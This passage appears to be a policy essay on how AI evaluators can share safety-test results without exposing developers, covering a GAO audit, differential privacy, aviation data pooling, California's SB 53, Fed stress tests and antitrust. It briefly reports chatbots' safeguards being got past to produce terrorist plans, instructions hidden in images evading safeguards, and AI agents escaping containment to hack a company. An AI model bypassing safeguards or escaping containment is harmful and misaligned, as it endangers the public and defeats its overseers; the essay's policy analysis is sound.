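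Congress can also do some of its own testing. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tried to get terrorist attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The safeguards of all four failed to stop them from developing detailed plans, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). GAO named the products, which come from competing companies.

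If an administration now punished only one of the four for this weakness, it would struggle to explain why it had spared the other three. This kind of audit can be done without White House permission, and it can expose an evaluator that publicly vouches for a favoured company's product when the product's safeguards, as sold, are no better than anyone else's. It can't reveal what an evaluator knows about unreleased models or models without safeguards.

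## What can be shared without exposing a developer

Because the four products whose safeguards failed were already on sale, the Government Accountability Office could name them. An evaluator that holds confidential information from five developers has a harder choice. Anything it shares may reveal a company's secret, but if it shares nothing, most of what it has learned is wasted.

### The case for publication

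Suppose an evaluator finds that one company's safeguards withstand seven hours of expert attack and another's withstand ten minutes. If it tells only ministers, and they cannot delay a release, the model with the weaker safeguards goes on sale anyway. The engineers who built that model may never learn that a competitor's safeguards are better, and a hospital choosing between the two products won't learn it either.

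Publishing the comparison would reach all of these people. It is also the main way an evaluator without legal powers can put pressure on a developer. Academics could check the comparison for mistakes, and officials who wrote a contract to suit one company would know that its rivals had read the same scores.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used to share its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It began publishing trends because it had come to think that the public needed the data too, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But it doesn't name the companies with weak safeguards, so a buyer can do very little with the information.

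The objections to sharing results are serious. Attackers and competitors' sales staff read published reports. A developer that voluntarily lends its model and is then publicly embarrassed may not lend the next one. A company that learns it has fallen behind may cut its safety testing to catch up, and one that learns its safeguards are the best may stop improving them. A detailed account of a test also helps developers train their models to pass it.

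These fears, however, apply to different parts of the record. The fear of a race is mostly about the capabilities of unreleased models, the fear of helping attackers is about unfixed weaknesses, and the fear of compromising the tests is about revealing their questions. None of them is a strong reason to withhold how long the safeguards of a model already on sale resisted attack last spring.

### Four ways to share

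| Form | Invented example | Main benefit | What others could learn about a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report with a rank | "Your safeguards held for three hours, fourth of five. The best held for seven." | Engineers find out that they could do better | A little about each rival |
| Warning to every developer | "Instructions hidden in image files get past many safeguards." | Companies fix a shared weakness quickly | A way to attack any company that hasn't fixed it |
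| Anonymous trend | "The average score rose from 50 to 54." | Ministers and the public see how fast the field is moving | Often an exact score, if there are few companies |
| Named result | "Company A's safeguards failed in ten minutes." | Buyers can choose, and outsiders can check | Everything in the result |

A private report is the least risky way to tell a developer how it compares, and the Fed now has to give banks something similar after a horizontal review. An evaluator could include ranks for safeguards but not for capability, so that companies compete on what governments want more of. But executives can ignore a report that nobody else has read, and the company in first place may conclude it has done enough.

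A warning sent to every developer can reveal which ones are vulnerable. If the evaluator writes that four of five companies share a weakness, the fifth learns that all its rivals have it and can immediately test the attack on their products. The evaluator can avoid this by telling the affected companies first, giving them time to fix the weakness, and then sending everyone the same message without a count. This works less well for AI than for ordinary software, because a developer may not know how to fix the flaw, and warning everyone once a deadline passes would then only expose its customers.

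Evaluators can also share with a small circle instead of the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report safety information to trusted people in government and industry, and that independent experts in universities and civil society receive the key parts and advise both. The experts could catch errors that the evaluator missed, but each person added to the circle could also leak the information.

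Named results are easier to publish when the company agrees. The AI Security Institute has directed readers to published accounts in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how the British and American evaluators found weaknesses in their systems and helped fix them. Consent protects the developer, but it also skews the published results in the company's favor, since companies are more willing to describe flaws they have fixed than flaws they haven't.

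### Why five companies can't stay anonymous

Anonymous trends can inform the public without naming any developer, but when they cover only a few companies, a reader can often work out the names with simple arithmetic.

Say that an evaluator publishes the average safeguard score of four developers, which is 50. A fifth developer then joins, the other scores stay the same, and the evaluator publishes a new average of 54. Everyone who knows which company joined can calculate its score:

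*5 × 54 − 4 × 50 = 70*

The developers can learn more than the public, because each knows its own score. A developer that scored 40 can subtract that from the total of 270 and find that the other four average 57.5. If it also knows that the newcomer scored 70, it can work out that the remaining three average 53.3. Four developers that pooled their scores could calculate the fifth developer's score exactly.

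Rounding helps somewhat. If the evaluator rounded both averages to the nearest whole number, the newcomer's score could be anywhere from 65.5 to 74.5. If it rounded to the nearest 5, it would publish 50 and 55, and the score could be anywhere from 52.5 to 97.5. But the public would have trouble telling a real improvement from an effect of the rounding, and further publications would narrow the range.

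Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's score can affect the probability of a published result. The publisher enforces the limit by adding random noise to the statistic, and a parameter, ε, sets how strict the limit is. If ε is 1, changing one company's score can multiply or divide the probability of any published figure by at most *e*, or about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise.

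For scores from 0 to 100, one company can move an average of five by at most 20 points. The more companies there are, the less any of them can move the average, and the less noise the publisher needs. Under the standard method:

*standard deviation of noise = √2 × 100 ÷ (number of companies × ε)*

| Companies in the average | Noise needed when ε = 1 (standard deviation, in points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28 |
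| 19, as in the 2009 bank stress test | 7.4 |
| 47 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 |

Noise of 28 points would make an average across five companies too inaccurate to be useful. If the true average were 54, the published figure would be off by more than 20 points about 37% of the time, and about 8% of the time it would fall below 0 or above 100. Running more tests on each model wouldn't help, because the noise has to hide any one company's result in an average of only five.

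The evaluator could set ε to 10, which cuts the noise to 2.8 points. But one company's score could then change the probability of a published figure by a factor of up to 22,000, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection. Four quarterly averages at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 4 over the year, which raises the maximum factor to about 55.

AISI has relied on leaving out names to avoid exposing developers. But when it compared two models' defences against biological misuse, it disclosed that they were released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, so a reader with a list of launch dates can rule out most pairs. The maker of either model would probably recognise its own result, which leaves few candidates for the other. A chart of the best score so far can also expose a developer, because each new record is one company's exact result.

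An evaluator with five developers shouldn't promise them anonymity in return for their cooperation, because readers could identify a developer by ruling out the others. It could honestly promise to delay publication until a model has launched and the developer has had time to fix the flaws.

### How American airlines pool their safety data

Anonymity works better in industries with more companies. Since 2007, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has collected flight data and safety reports written by crews and maintenance staff from competing American airlines. According to ASIAS, the non-profit research contractor MITRE safeguards the airlines' data with identities removed. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says that airlines, unions, manufacturers and government bodies sit on the programme's board, and that analysts work under agreements the data's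 owners have accepted.

According to ASIAS's history of the programme, an airline has been able since 2010 to compare its record with a de-identified norm for the group, which shows how far it is from the norm but not which rival is worse. NBAA (2019), the business aviation association, counted 47 participating airlines and 88 business operators. If one of 47 airlines subtracts its own figure from the group average, it is left with an average of the 46 others, which reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

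An analysis of the pooled data on cockpit warnings about terrain led a joint team from industry and government to adopt three safety measures. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the agency's inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that the programme identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't. An AI evaluator could easily do the same by describing a weakness without naming any developer, then asking every developer what it has done about it.

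It is harder to tell how many accidents the programme has prevented. In 2007, the year ASIAS was chartered, the joint safety team had already reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal commercial accidents, so the programme can't have caused that fall.

ASIAS also didn't prevent the worst recent American accident. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. Safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in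 time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

The agency that failed to act could have used the data, so secrecy was not the main cause. But the board still asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to list every such encounter, with its location, in a public database. Pilots, airports and journalists could then notice a cluster that officials had overlooked. The database could show where the danger was without ranking the airlines. AI evaluators could likewise publish how often a type of failure occurs and under what conditions, although there are so few developers that readers would sometimes guess whose model was involved.

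### California's anonymous incident reports

California is about to try anonymous reporting on AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

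From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars the office from including anything in that report that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The public can't obtain the underlying reports through a records request. The office or the attorney general may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the same kinds of risk.

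CalMatters (2025) points out that the yearly report won't show which models pose a threat. The report may also hide less than intended. Suppose it lists six incidents, and newspapers have already covered two of them. A developer that reported one of the other four knows that the remaining three happened at other companies, and its engineers may be able to guess which companies from a short description. Customers would learn the least because they don't have this knowledge.

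Yearly incident totals can also leave out serious events. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that after OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, California considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. A total that omits the best-known case of its kind could falsely reassure people.

Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and note that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If several states publish totals for slightly different sets of companies, readers can subtract one total from another, as with the averages of four and five developers. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require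 independent safety testing (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those changes would give the state much more to compare and make its rules on publication more important.

### The dispute over the Fed's stress-test models

The Federal Reserve publishes the results of its annual stress test by bank name. In October 2025, its board voted to propose ending the secrecy around the test's models too, by publishing them and the scenarios for comment (Federal Reserve, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, 2025).

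Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the Fed's stress test had always had limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year, and no meaningful appeals process. She was disappointed that it took a lawsuit to make the board act, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Her complaint about appeals would also apply to an AI evaluator, because a developer told that it came last of five can't show that the test was unfair if it knows nothing about how the test works.

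Michael Barr, the only governor to dissent, expected banks to exploit what they learned. In Barr (2025), *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he predicted that they would buy more of the risky assets whose losses the models underestimate, and temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer. They would also put less effort into their own risk management, which could produce a "model monoculture" in which every bank overlooks the same danger. Banks would object only to the parts of a model that raised their capital requirements, so their comments would push the test toward lower requirements.

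Barr also warned that revised versions of three models would have projected about $115 billion more capital than the existing ones. That difference comes from changing the models, which the Fed proposed at the same time, not from publishing them. His other predictions are harder to test so soon. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the board had voted to keep banks' capital buffers at their existing levels until 2027 while it overhauled the test. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr took this as a sign that the comment process was already making the test stagnate.

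He has compared publishing the models to handing out exam questions in advance, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. The comparison fits AI testing even better than banking, because a bank has to move real money to exploit a model, while a developer only has to add the questions to its training data. Barr's point that publication can't be undone applies equally to both.

An evaluator can address much of Bowman's complaint without giving away its test questions. It can publish its scoring rules and a few sample tasks, show each developer the transcripts of its own model, and let an independent reviewer with access to every developer's results hear appeals. It can also publish whole tests after retiring them, so that outsiders can check whether the old comparisons were sound.

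### What antitrust law allows

A report about rivals can also cause legal trouble for the companies that receive it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself. Courts usually weigh its harm to competition against its benefits, under the "rule of reason", and they worry most when companies in industries with few sellers share current prices or future plans.

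Passing the information through a third party doesn't remove the risk. Rivals that coordinate through a common partner form what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that listed all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy even without direct evidence that they had agreed with one another.

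From 1996 to 2023, American antitrust enforcers had a policy of normally not challenging certain health-care surveys of prices and pay, and lawyers in other industries relied on it too. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to draw on at least five providers, none with more than a quarter of the weight. Recipients also had to be unable to identify any provider's figures. A simple average of five AI developers would meet the conditions on number and weight but could easily fail the last one. The enforcers have since withdrawn the policy, so meeting every condition no longer gives a survey that assurance.

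Agri Stats collected data from competing meat processors and sent them anonymized reports. Chicken buyers alleged in court that the reports were so detailed that producers could work out which figures belonged to which rival. The Justice Department sued the company in a separate case in 2023.

What the evaluator sends matters as much as how it sends it. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak is fairly safe under antitrust law, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Sharing a rival's launch date is much riskier. Government involvement wouldn't automatically protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval gave oil companies no immunity for propping up petrol prices.

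In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. The complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It relies almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

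On 12 September Dario Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down and suggested a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

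The suit alleges an agreement to slow down and doesn't involve information passed on by an evaluator. It still matters for evaluators, because companies that make such an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it. They could find out from regular private reports on how capable each rival's unreleased models are. An evaluator that sent these reports could end up helping to enforce an agreement that a court later found illegal. Reports limited to safeguards would be much less useful for that purpose.

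Few people outside the companies want to solve this with an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair doubted the companies' sincerity, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

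Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured one of these routes, the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Developers could request a letter before an evaluator sends them its first ranking, and attach a sample report to show the department exactly what each company would learn about the others.
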